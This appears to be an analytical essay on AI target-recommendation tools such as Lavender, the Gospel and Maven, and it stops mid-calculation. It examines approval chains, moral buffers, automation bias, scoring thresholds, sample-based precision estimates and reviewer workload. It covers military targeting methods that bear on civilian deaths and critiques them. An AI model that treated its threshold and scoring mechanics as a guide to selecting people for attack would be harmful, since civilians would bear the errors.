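# Fast approval of AI-recommended targets and the moral buffer

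## What AI targeting tools do, who approves a strike, and what a moral buffer is

Several armed forces use target-recommendation tools, software that sorts through intelligence data and suggests people, buildings or sites to attack. A human approves or rejects each suggestion, and these militaries point to that approval when asked who decided on a strike.

Critics answer that the approval is often a formality. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer who had used a tool called Lavender during the war in Gaza described spending about twenty seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officer was one of six who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals that Israel used AI to identify thousands of targets* quotes the remark. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) carries an extract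 from Abraham's article in which a source uses the phrase "rubber stamp", meaning an approval that almost never changes the outcome because the approver does not test the recommendation.

In a statement on its data technologies, published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) called it "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously. According to the statement, trained analysts always identify the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

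The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because the officer described one person's check, while the IDF described a procedure that involves several people. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on an international law blog, found the accounts "at least partially consonant" and asked whether anyone does a second round of analysis after the machine's initial one, before the target goes to the team that handles the strike. Answering that requires knowing what the tools produce and who is supposed to review it.

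### The tools

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other structures. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes it as an algorithm that turns surveillance data into lists of targets. The IDF describes it more narrowly, as a tool that combines separate data sets and suggests certain physical objects for an analyst to examine more closely. The IDF first used it in operations in 2021.

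In late 2023, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community to sort the targets Israel struck in Gaza into four groups: ordinary military targets (such as rocket launchers and weapons stores), tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets" (the army's term for high-rises and public buildings). A reviewer can often recognise a rocket launcher in a photograph, but a photograph of an apartment block doesn't show whether a resident belongs to Hamas, so the reviewer has to examine the intelligence that links the building to an armed group.

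According to Human Rights Watch, Lavender gives residents of Gaza a numerical score for how likely each is to belong to an armed group. The IDF calls it a "general-purpose database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack.

The Where's Daddy? system tracks mobile phones and alerts operators when someone already marked as a target enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details. An alert does not establish that the person is a lawful target. It shows only where a phone is, and because people in a war zone change phones, the target may no longer be the one carrying it.

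The Maven Smart System is American, and its main contractor is the software company Palantir. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen describe it in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The system puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in the video with yellow boxes, and human analysts are responsible for confirming the labels. The user can then pick a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

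Maven therefore covers more of the path to a strike than the Israeli tools do in any public description of them. Accounts differ on how much the Israeli tools do. In *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Noah Sylvia doubted reports that the Gospel produces finished targets with civilian casualty estimates. To do so, it would have to weigh the reliability of many kinds of data and assemble a usable target profile, and Sylvia thought commanders would not trust a machine with that. Sylvia thought it more likely that the software points to areas of interest and humans build the target. The argument rests on plausibility rather than inside knowledge, and part of it is out of date, since Maven now does much of the data fusion that Sylvia thought far ahead of any fielded system. The point about trust is harder to dismiss. Sylvia expected commanders to want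 several human sources to cross-check each target, which would use up some of the time the software saved. But Abraham's sources described an army that gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists.

None of these tools is an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, defines them as weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. The Israeli tools pass information to planners, and a person separately decides on the attack and carries it out. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) therefore treats Lavender as an AI decision support system.

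During the Iraq war, operators of the American Patriot air-defence system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and if they did nothing, the engagement went ahead. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in that war, killing three people. With a target-recommendation tool, by contrast, no strike goes ahead until someone approves it, which is a real safeguard if that person has grounds for approving. Human Rights Watch worries that users often cannot have such grounds, because they cannot check how a machine-learning system arrived at its output, and the output looks accurate and unbiased.

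### The approval chain

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) details the steps that should be followed from first suggesting a target to striking it. Israel is not a NATO member, and the United States follows its own doctrine where the two differ, but the IDF's outline of its procedure includes many of the same steps. A doctrine instructs staff but is not evidence that they followed it on a given day.

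The chain begins with nomination, when somebody adds a person, a building or a piece of equipment to a list of candidates. A candidate only has to deserve a closer look, and a fairly weak reason is enough. The IDF says it uses the Gospel and Lavender at this stage.

Target development comes next and involves most of the intelligence work. Analysts have to establish what the candidate is, where it is, what it does and why it matters to the enemy, and they collect the answers in a target folder. Intelligence staff also check that the material is accurate. For example, if software has flagged a man because he shares a chat group with a known militant, an analyst should read the messages at this stage to find out whether the group plans attacks or arranges football matches.

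Validation determines whether the target belongs on the list. The operations staff lead it, usually through a board chaired by the commander or a delegate. They check whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether attacking it would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources behind the file are accurate and credible. Validation alone does not authorize a strike. NATO warns its staff that calling something a "target" does not mean that forces can lawfully attack it.

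Legal advice runs alongside all of this, and NATO wants lawyers involved from the beginning. They advise, while the commander remains responsible. Their question is whether the attack would meet three duties under the law of armed conflict:

- Distinction: attackers must tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at military objectives.
- Proportionality: the civilian harm that attackers expect must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
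- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians.

Human Rights Watch points out that the law presumes people to be civilians, and NATO's text applies a similar presumption to objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Because doubt counts in the civilian's favour, a reviewer who cannot tell whether a recommendation is right can reject it. In Israel, according to Sylvia, military lawyers must sign off on every target, even if there are hundreds in a day. The IDF's statement lists legal considerations among the things a commander weighs, but does not mention a lawyer's signature.

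A collateral damage estimate forecasts the civilian harm that a strike would cause. NATO uses the American method, in which certified analysts assess what is near the target and then model different weapons, methods and times of attack to reduce the risk. The forecast depends on knowing how many people are nearby. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the Israeli army has files on the vast majority of potential targets in Gaza, each with the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had posted online, apparently by mistake, which divided Gaza into 620 blocks. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for, but the data resembled press descriptions of the system that tracked the evacuation of northern Gaza.

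The commander then decides whether to strike, using the estimate and everything else the staff have found. Even when the estimated harm is within a level that higher command has already authorised, NATO requires the commander to decide whether it would be excessive for this particular target. The IDF likewise says its procedures require a separate assessment for every strike and forbid approval by category. In the IDF, the intelligence officers who identify targets do not decide whether to attack them.

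Hours or days can pass between that decision and the release of a weapon, so somebody has to check just before the strike that the target file is still accurate, for example that the target hasn't moved and a family hasn't come home. NATO's procedure for fast-moving operations calls for forces to track the target continuously, to keep it positively identified and to follow the movements of civilians around it. Whoever carries out the attack should cancel or suspend it if the objective turns out not to be military, or if the expected civilian harm has become excessive.

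All of this takes time, which staff do not always have. They plan for deliberate targets in advance. Dynamic targets appear during operations, or are discovered too late to include in the plan, and staff handle them at short notice, typically within the current 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* cautions against equating dynamic targets with moving ones. Planners can schedule attacks on many mobile targets, and staff may discover a building too late to include it in the plan.

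Staff can shorten the targeting process more when they already know about the target. If a rocket launcher has been on the validated list for a month and only its position was missing, most of the early work is done, and staff can go almost straight to the collateral damage estimate and the final approval. An unexpected target is harder because staff still have to develop, validate and prioritise it, only much faster. For the most urgent cases, NATO has commanders decide beforehand, where they can, which kinds of target qualify, who may authorise an attack and how much collateral damage that person may accept. It also pushes the authority to approve down to the lowest practical level and lets commanders accept more risk within the law. It still requires positive identification, the collateral damage estimate, compliance with the legal limits and the final approval.

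So the length of one person's check shows little on its own. Twenty seconds may be enough for an officer to confirm that nothing has changed in a file that analysts spent weeks building, but it is much less likely to be enough if no human has looked at the target before.

A long list of approvals is weak evidence that a target was properly checked, because the later steps mostly take the target's identity as given. An analyst who models the blast around a house does not investigate whether the man inside belongs to Hamas. A lawyer works largely from a file that someone else wrote, though NATO expects lawyers to ask for more intelligence when they need it. If target development was cursory, its mistakes can pass through every later approval. An outsider most needs to know whether anyone between the tool and the commander examined the underlying intelligence and was free to reject the target.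 The answer should be in the formal records of decisions and advice that NATO calls for, especially during target development and at the commander's decision.

Software can also combine steps that used to be separate. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven now does in one system what used to take eight or nine, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those transfers wasted time, but they may also have given one more person a chance to notice that something was wrong. Mande and Allen write that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but they cite figures on speed and staffing, not errors.

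### The moral buffer and automation bias

Critics also object to what approval feels like to the person giving it. Another of Abraham's six officers said of Lavender: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had described something like this two decades earlier, first in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) and more fully in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). A moral buffer is psychological distance, created by an interface or machine, that lets people feel less responsible for harm they help to cause. One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a hospital scoring system that helps doctors judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but overworked staff who have seen it prove right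 many times may start to treat its output as the decision, and feel that the computer, not they, turned off the life support. Cummings distinguished the buffer from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the way people suspend their self-censure in order to do something reprehensible. The buffer is the device or procedure that makes this mental process easier. Cummings thought designers should take this possibility seriously, but had not measured the effect in people who approve strikes.

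The officer's remark fits the idea of a moral buffer, though not perfectly. The same officer trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier, in an army where everyone had lost people on October 7. "Easier" could mean that the officer felt less burdened because a machine was involved, or that the officer thought the machine's output was more reliable than a grieving soldier's judgment.

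Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. Cummings describes people who, once a computer has given them an answer, ignore information that contradicts it or never look for any. This is a fault in how people handle evidence, and it leads to mistakes. A moral buffer instead changes how someone feels about a decision, and the person can feel no moral weight even when the decision is correct.

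An analyst can review a target poorly and still feel fully responsible for the strike, or review it well and feel little responsibility. Suppose one analyst accepts a false match because the screen looked authoritative, but knows the whole time that a man will die because of that click. A second analyst opens every intercept, rejects the weak cases and approves the sound ones, but treats the approvals as routine paperwork. More time and better access to sources might have helped the first analyst, but there is no obvious reason why they would change anything for the second.

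The remedies may even conflict. An extra reviewer may catch an error, provided they look at the evidence afresh. But people tend to feel less responsible for a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing, so Cummings suggested designing systems to involve as few people as possible in the decision. Cummings added that nobody yet understood well whether this effect extends to moral responsibility when a group works through a computer. If it does, the series of approvals that protects civilians from one analyst's mistake could also make each approver feel that someone else made the choice.

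## How scores and thresholds decide who reaches the list

Lavender reportedly scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100, and anyone who scored above a chosen threshold became a possible target. This account comes from six anonymous intelligence officers whom Yuval Abraham interviewed for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call.

Two senior officers had already described very similar systems. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, in 2021, published *The Human-Machine Team* that year under a pen name. The book explains how to build a "target machine" that scores people on hundreds or thousands of characteristics, though it never mentions Lavender. In February 2023 the head of the unit's AI centre, known publicly as Colonel Yoav, lectured at Tel Aviv University about a tool that finds dangerous people by their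 similarity to known militants.

Later reporters heard much the same. Three people familiar with the systems described the scoring to the Washington Post, whose investigation the NZ Herald reprinted. An intelligence officer who had used the systems told the Associated Press that the ranking ran from 0 to 100, in an investigation the Irish Examiner reprinted as *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*. Nearly all of these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one outlet, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among witnesses known to be independent.

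### How a person gets a score

Engineers start with people the army already believes to be militants. The software picks out characteristics, or "features", that these people tend to share, then looks for them in everyone else. Examples in Sariel's book include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. The Post's sources added being named in Hamas files. The AP's officer mentioned intercepted calls and family ties, such as a father who was a known militant and had served time.

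Some of these are much better evidence than others. A name in Hamas's own files is fairly direct evidence, but people get new phones for many reasons, especially in a war. Human Rights Watch notes that on 13 October 2023 Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours. After that, a change of address mostly showed that somebody had fled. A model trained before the war would need correcting for this, and none of these accounts mentions a correction.

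Human Rights Watch believes that the tool in the lecture was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier learns from confirmed examples of both kinds, say militants and civilians. Positive-unlabelled learning is for cases where the confirmed examples are all of one kind and everyone else is unknown. (Human Rights Watch glosses the unlabelled people as "negative", which is slightly off, since some of them are militants whom nobody has identified, and the purpose is to find them.)

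Take an invented town of 100,000 people, of whom 5,000 are militants. The army has identified 1,000 of them.

1. The engineers label the 1,000 known militants. They leave the other 99,000 people unlabelled, including the 4,000 militants nobody knows about.
2. They train a model to tell labelled people from unlabelled ones, so it learns which features are more common among the labelled.
3. They run the model over the 99,000. Some of these people resemble the labelled group so closely that the model gives them high values, and they become the new suspects.
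4. They adjust the values. Until this step the model has estimated how likely a person is to be *labelled*, which is lower than the chance of being a militant, because the army has labelled only some of the militants.
5. They rank everyone and choose a threshold.

The adjustment in step 4 rests on a simple relation:

chance of being labelled = *c* × chance of being a militant

Here *c* is the share of all militants whom the army has already identified. In the invented town it is 1,000 divided by 5,000, or 0.2. If the model gives a man a value of 0.16, his chance of being a militant is 0.16 divided by 0.2, or 80 percent. But the army doesn't know that there are 5,000 militants. If it believes there are 2,500, it will set *c* at 0.4 and put the same man's chance at 40 percent, though his place in the ranking will stay the same.

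Human Rights Watch says that a process like this relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is a harsh description of a standard technique, but the engineers do have to guess or estimate how many militants they have yet to find.

The relation also assumes that the known militants are a fair sample of all militants, which was probably untrue in Gaza. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the known ones were presumably more senior or more closely watched. A model trained on them could learn what a commander's phone records look like and rate a commander's cousin above a foot soldier. Abraham's sources described roughly similar mistakes, saying that Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, police officers and civil defence workers because they communicated in similar ways to militants. They said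 it also flagged people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one.

Some of the training labels may also have been wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If civil defence workers are labelled as operatives, the model learns to associate their calling patterns with being an operative and will flag more people with similar patterns.

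In the simpler system pictured in the Opinio Juris post, humans write down the attributes of a Hamas member and the machine finds people who fit. Sariel's book allows for both approaches, with humans selecting the features at first and the machine finding its own over time. A reviewer, like anyone else, can read a rule such as "male, of fighting age, connected to somebody in Hamas's administration" and object that it is far too broad, but would find it much harder to object to a pattern spread across thousands of features.

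### What the IDF denies

The IDF denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist" in its reply to the Guardian, which published the officers' accounts alongside +972. The IDF's fuller statement on its data technologies says that being in the Lavender database is not enough on its own to make someone a target. It neither confirms nor denies that the people in the database have scores.

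The accounts may differ because the database and the scoring model are separate pieces of software that officers called by one name. This is plausible, since the Post's sources described hundreds of algorithms feeding into one another, and it would make the IDF's description of Lavender true. It would not make the IDF's broader denial true, because that denial covers any AI system. The IDF could also distinguish ranking people by their resemblance to militants from predicting that they are militants, but this distinction has little practical meaning once somebody sets a threshold and treats everyone above it as a suspected militant.

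The lecture is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the denial. Ynetnews reported it at the time, months before the war. Colonel Yoav called the tool for locating "dangerous individuals" one of the most substantial the unit had built, and said it did in seconds what used to take hundreds of hours. A former military lawyer who replied to the Opinio Juris post warned against treating the claims of unnamed sources as established fact. That warning is fair about the details of Lavender, but it doesn't apply to a talk that an Israeli colonel gave in public.

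The lecture shows that the unit had such a tool in 2021 and was proud of it in 2023, but it is little evidence of how officers used the tool after October 7. In Ynetnews's summary, the tool picked out the leaders of rocket units from "a large pool of known militants", which is far easier than picking militants out of 2.3 million people. The slides that Abraham obtained show the more ambitious version, in which the machine rates other Palestinians by their similarity to known operatives.

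The army probably had software that scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The score's influence depends on what analysts did with it afterwards.

### The sample check

According to Abraham's sources, officers at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it had correctly identified the Hamas affiliation of 90 percent of them. The army then authorised sweeping use of the system.

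Abraham's article calls this figure accuracy, but it is precision, the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, because staff sampled only people Lavender had already flagged. It doesn't measure how many militants the system missed.

A few hundred cases are enough for a decent estimate. If the sample was 300 names, of which 270 were correct, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300, or about 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 87 to 93 percent. If staff chose the names at random and judged them correctly, chance is unlikely to have moved the result much.

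B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. At a ten percent error rate, 3,700 of them were wrongly listed, and the interval runs from about 2,400 to 5,000. This figure counts listings, not deaths, and the army did not strike everyone on the list. It also leaves out relatives and neighbours, who could die whether or not the listing was correct.

The same 3,700 wrongly listed people are only about 0.16 percent of the Gaza residents who were not militants, but they are one in ten of the people on the list. A defender of the system could truthfully cite the first figure, and a critic the second. The figures differ because civilians far outnumber militants, so even a tiny error rate among 2.26 million people produces thousands of names. For somebody reviewing a name on the list, the relevant figure is one in ten, because the reviewer sees only people the system has flagged.

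A more serious problem is that the checkers reportedly counted a target as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas. Under the IDF's own procedures, a person is a lawful target if they belong to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or take a direct part in hostilities. A police officer or a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry may be affiliated with Hamas without meeting either condition. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the people who trained the system, they would have counted some of these people as correct targets, and the true precision would be below 90 percent. If they worked from the same surveillance data as the software, they could also have repeated its mistakes.

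The sample might also not have caught mistakes about who was holding a phone. B. said that most of Lavender's errors happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. A checker could confirm that the name on the file belonged to a Hamas member and still not know who would be carrying his phone on the night of the strike.

+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a separate intelligence database, leaked later, that in May 2025 named 47,653 people as active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Sources said the list came from the groups' own internal documents, which the journalists could not verify. So 37,000 was not an absurd number of militants to look for, but nobody can say how many of the people Lavender marked were on the other list without comparing the names.

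Critics tend to overlook an argument made by the officers who defended the system. B. preferred a statistical mechanism to a grieving soldier, and human analysts do make mistakes, so a 10 percent error rate might be an improvement. Testing this would require the error rate of analysts working without the software on the same kind of target, which neither the army nor its critics have produced. The older procedure for killing a commander at home involved cross-checking evidence about one person at length. Another source said such checking was not worth an officer's time for a junior militant, and that the army had to accept the margin of error.

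"Mistakes were treated statistically", one source said, and the protocol was to go ahead without knowing whether the machine was right in the particular case. That may be a coherent policy, but it does not verify the target. An average accuracy of 90 percent does not help a reviewer identify the one wrong name in ten. According to the officers, the remaining check was whether the target was male, which could not distinguish a militant from his brother.

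### Lowering the threshold

Colonel Yoav said in the lecture, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and added that people make the final decisions. B. said that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Superiors shouted for more targets, B. said, and the army got through the ones it had very quickly.

In an invented example, 10,000 people score above the original threshold, and 95 percent of them are militants. An officer then lowers the threshold, which adds 10,000 people with lower scores to the list, of whom 70 percent are militants.

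| | People | Precision | Militants | Wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 10,000 | 95% | 9,500 | 500 |
| Added people | 10,000 | 70% | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Whole list | 20,000 | 82.5% | 16,500 | 3,500 |

The list has doubled, and the number of wrongly listed people has risen sevenfold. A sample taken from the original list would have shown 95 percent accuracy, but that figure doesn't apply to the longer list, which is 82.5 percent accurate overall. Accuracy on the day of a strike may be lower still. If the army has already worked through the original list, only the added people are left to strike, and three in ten of them are wrongly listed.

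The percentages are made up, but the direction of the effect is fairly clear. If higher scores mean a higher chance of being a militant, people just below the old threshold are less likely to be militants than people above it. If they don't, the scores are useless. So the reported 90 percent applies at best to the threshold in force when staff took the sample. Abraham's sources do not mention a new sample after each change.

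B. said the number of targets also depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the machine began to flag civil defence workers and police. A broader definition changes what the scores measure, whereas a lower threshold only admits people with lower scores. Under a broad definition, a rescue worker could get a very high score even if the threshold never moved, so a record of the threshold would not reveal the change.

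Either change settles thousands of cases at once. In the example, the officer who lowers the threshold accepts 3,000 more wrongly listed people without reading any of their names. Reviewers then see the results one case at a time, and none of them sees the trade-off. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". Whether or not that larger claim is right, a threshold can have this effect, because the records list thousands of individual approvals even though much of the judgement lies in one choice about how many mistakes to tolerate.

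The effect of a low threshold depends on how analysts check the names. If they examine every name from scratch, a low threshold mostly wastes their time, and the list is a place to start looking. This is close to how the IDF describes its tools, and the Opinio Juris post accepted that 37,000 names could be useful in that way if the army had enough analysts. The Washington Post's sources said a rule had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction. At the start of the war the army cut this to one, and in some cases soldiers attacked with no corroboration at all, so the threshold effectively determined who was attacked.

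It is unclear how senior the people who made these choices were. Human Rights Watch says only that military officers reportedly set the threshold. One of Abraham's sources described a related decision. When the number of attacks dropped, the source added about 1,200 targets, "totally of my own accord", to the software that tracked when people came home. At a 10 percent error rate, about 120 of them would have been wrongly listed. In retrospect, it seemed to the source like a serious decision that the army did not reserve for high levels of command.

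### What a score tells a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer sees a man with a score of 80. If the model works reasonably well, he resembles known operatives more than a man with a score of 60 does. The reviewer would be right to read the score as an 80 percent chance that he is a militant only if the scores were calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 people with that score were militants.

A ranking doesn't need calibrated scores, because halving every score would leave everybody in the same order, with the same people in the top 37,000. To take an extreme case, suppose that a score of 80 meant only that a man ranked above 80 percent of the population. The top fifth of Gaza is 460,000 people. Even if it included all 47,653 people in the army's later database, only about one in ten of that group would be a militant. There is no evidence that Lavender's scores worked this way, and the Post's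 sources described them as estimates of likelihood. But the number on the screen looks the same in either case, and there is no public evidence that anybody tested the scores for calibration. Testers would also have needed to repeat the test as the war changed how people in Gaza lived and used their phones.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that a certainty figure could make targeting more transparent and accurate if the analyst and the commander understand how the model produced it and other intelligence corroborates the identification. The Post's sources said that an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former senior official doubted that even the person preparing the report always knew. Experiments can test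 whether displaying a confidence figure helps people catch errors, but a commander who doesn't know that an algorithm was involved won't know to ask how reliable it is.

A score also combines evidence of very different quality into one number. Several suspicious features may stem from a single mistake, such as linking the wrong phone to a man, which would bring another person's calls, contacts and movements into his file. A high score doesn't show that the underlying intelligence is right, either. An internal audit found that some of the army's language software misunderstood Arabic slang, and one officer told the AP of targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translations into Hebrew.

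An officer told the AP that the targeting system had wrongly identified a list of high-school students as potential militants. The only incriminating item in their files was a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals", an exam list with at least 1,000 names. The officer noticed the mistake by looking at the document, and worried about colleagues, some younger than 20, who were under pressure to find targets quickly.

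## How many targets reviewers receive and how much time that leaves

A reviewer needs about a minute to notice the word "finals" at the top of a spreadsheet. Whether they have that minute depends on how many targets arrive in a day and how many people share the work. Published figures are a poor guide to either, because people use "targets" to mean what software recommends, what humans approve or what forces strike. A reviewer's workload depends on the recommendations, but many of the best-known figures count strikes.

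The US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour changed meaning as it was repeated. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote that US Army leaders hoped firing units would make 1,000 decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets", so the figure included decisions not to strike. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* referred to 1,000 targets rather than 1,000 decisions. A summary of that article, shown beside Military Times' *Georgia reloaded*, described small teams that "identify and strike" 1,000 targets an hour.

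### Israel's figures

According to the most repeated Israeli figure, the army went from producing 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day during the eleven-day war of May 2021. The figure comes from Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, a 2023 interview with Aviv Kochavi, who had recently retired as chief of staff. He said that the army's new Targeting Directorate produced the 100 targets a day and that forces attacked half of them.

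Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase. But according to JNS's *IDF identifies as many targets in a month*, Kochavi told a conference while still in the job that a year's worth of targets now took "a month or two, depending on the arena". That is a six- to twelvefold increase. Fifty a year also can't cover all the army's targets. The IDF said it struck 1,500 targets in Gaza in 2021, and preparing them all in advance at 50 a year would have taken thirty years.

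The comparison is also between peacetime and war, when rocket crews come out and fire, so some of the increase would have happened without AI. A senior intelligence officer quoted in The Times of Israel's *IDF says it’s using AI* said that in war "the enemy behaves differently and creates new opportunities".

The software alone seems to have produced fewer than 100 targets a day. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, estimated in WYSU's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, an NPR report, that twenty officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. He said the Gospel and its associated systems could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. That is 50 to 120 times faster, but only about 17 to 20 targets a day. NPR also attributed about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in 2021 to the Gospel, whereas Kochavi's rate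 would have given 1,100 new targets over the eleven days. The "machine" Kochavi praised was probably the whole directorate, which he described as hundreds of officers and soldiers with AI tools, and the Gospel was one of those tools.

In October 2023 Israel began striking much faster than it was finding new targets. By 12 October the air force had dropped about 6,000 bombs on 3,600 targets, according to the statement reported in Business Insider's *Israel's air force said it's bombed the Gaza Strip 6,000 times* (2023). An earlier announcement put the total at 800 targets in the first 20 hours. By early November it had passed 12,000, or more than 400 a day. Yet Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reported at about the same time that the directorate was producing some 150 new targets a day. (Its headline has the 12,000 as targets "identified", and its text has them as targets struck.)

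Targets prepared before the war must have accounted for much of the gap. The directorate entered the war with several thousand of them in Gaza, and RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) describes Israeli systems that "bank" targets before a conflict and keep thousands of them up to date. The Jewish Press (2024) reported that as the bank ran down, the IDF relied on AI to produce hundreds more.

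The pace of strikes fell as well. Of the 29,000 targets that Israel reported striking in Gaza in the first four months, it struck 15,000 in the first five weeks, according to Breaking Defense (2024). That leaves about 160 targets a day for the rest of the period, close to the rate at which the directorate had been producing them. A truce and the move to ground fighting probably explain part of the fall.

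It is unclear whether any of these figures is a count of approved targets. The directorate's targets have presumably been approved by an analyst but not yet by a commander. There may be no record of how many suggestions analysts rejected in 2021, because the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, found that the Israeli military had not kept data on the targets its analysts discarded.

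### Maven's figures

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models, and 5,000 with them. "Process" might mean anything from marking a truck on a map to sending a finished file to a commander. Both figures describe what the system could do, and operators may never have received 5,000 targets in a day. CSIS quotes an anonymous official in Manson's book who credited language models with a fivefold increase in speed, so the 5,000 figure may be an estimate based on that increase rather than a measurement.

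The reported numbers of actual recommendations have been lower. In 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find possible targets for Ukraine, which decided what to strike. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, the corps sent Ukraine 70 targets on some days and 267 on its record day.

In the 2026 war in Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 6,000 in the first ten days, according to Manson in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). That is about 550 a day after the first day. These figures count strikes, and while some of the targets appeared during the fighting, planners had chosen others beforehand. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* puts the normal timeline for deliberate planning of daily air missions at 72 hours, so staff could have reviewed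 many of the first day's targets well before the war began.

| What somebody counted | Stage | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel and related tools, Mimran's estimate | Recommended to analysts | 17–20 |
| Israel's directorate, May 2021 | Recommended to commanders | 100 |
| Israel's directorate, autumn 2023 | Recommended to commanders | 150 |
| Maven for Ukraine, record day | Recommended to Ukraine | 267 |
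| Maven's capacity, before and after language models | "Processed" | 1,000, then 5,000 |
| Any of these systems | Approved | No clear figure |
| Gaza, 2021 war | Struck | About 140 |
| Gaza, first 20 hours in October 2023 | Struck | 960 (800 in 20 hours) |
| Gaza, first 100 hours in October 2023 | Struck | About 860 (3,600 in 100 hours) |
| Iran, first 24 hours | Struck | Over 1,000 |

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

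Probasco's brief is also the source of a much-quoted staffing comparison. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 staff to match the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The brief does not define "performance" or report how many mistakes either group made. The Iraq cell was fighting a war, while the exercises start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. More people handle a target than the twenty in one cell. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that about 2,500 people regularly used Maven that year at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

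Still, a smaller staff could give each target as much scrutiny as before. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such tools his analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, which leaves 18 minutes of analysis in a ten-hour day. If software did all the gathering, one analyst could handle about 33 times as many targets and still spend as long analysing each one.

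Cukor's figure is rough, but if it applied to the Iraq cell, the 2,000 people there did as much analysis as 60 people analyzing full-time. A team of 20 could then give each target at most a third as much thought, even if the software did everything else perfectly.

### Working out the review time

The average time for one review is the total time reviewers have, divided by the number of reviews they have to do:

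average review time = (reviewers × working time) ÷ (targets × reviews per target)

Twenty reviewers working ten hours each have 12,000 minutes between them. If every target that Maven could process went to them, the averages would be:

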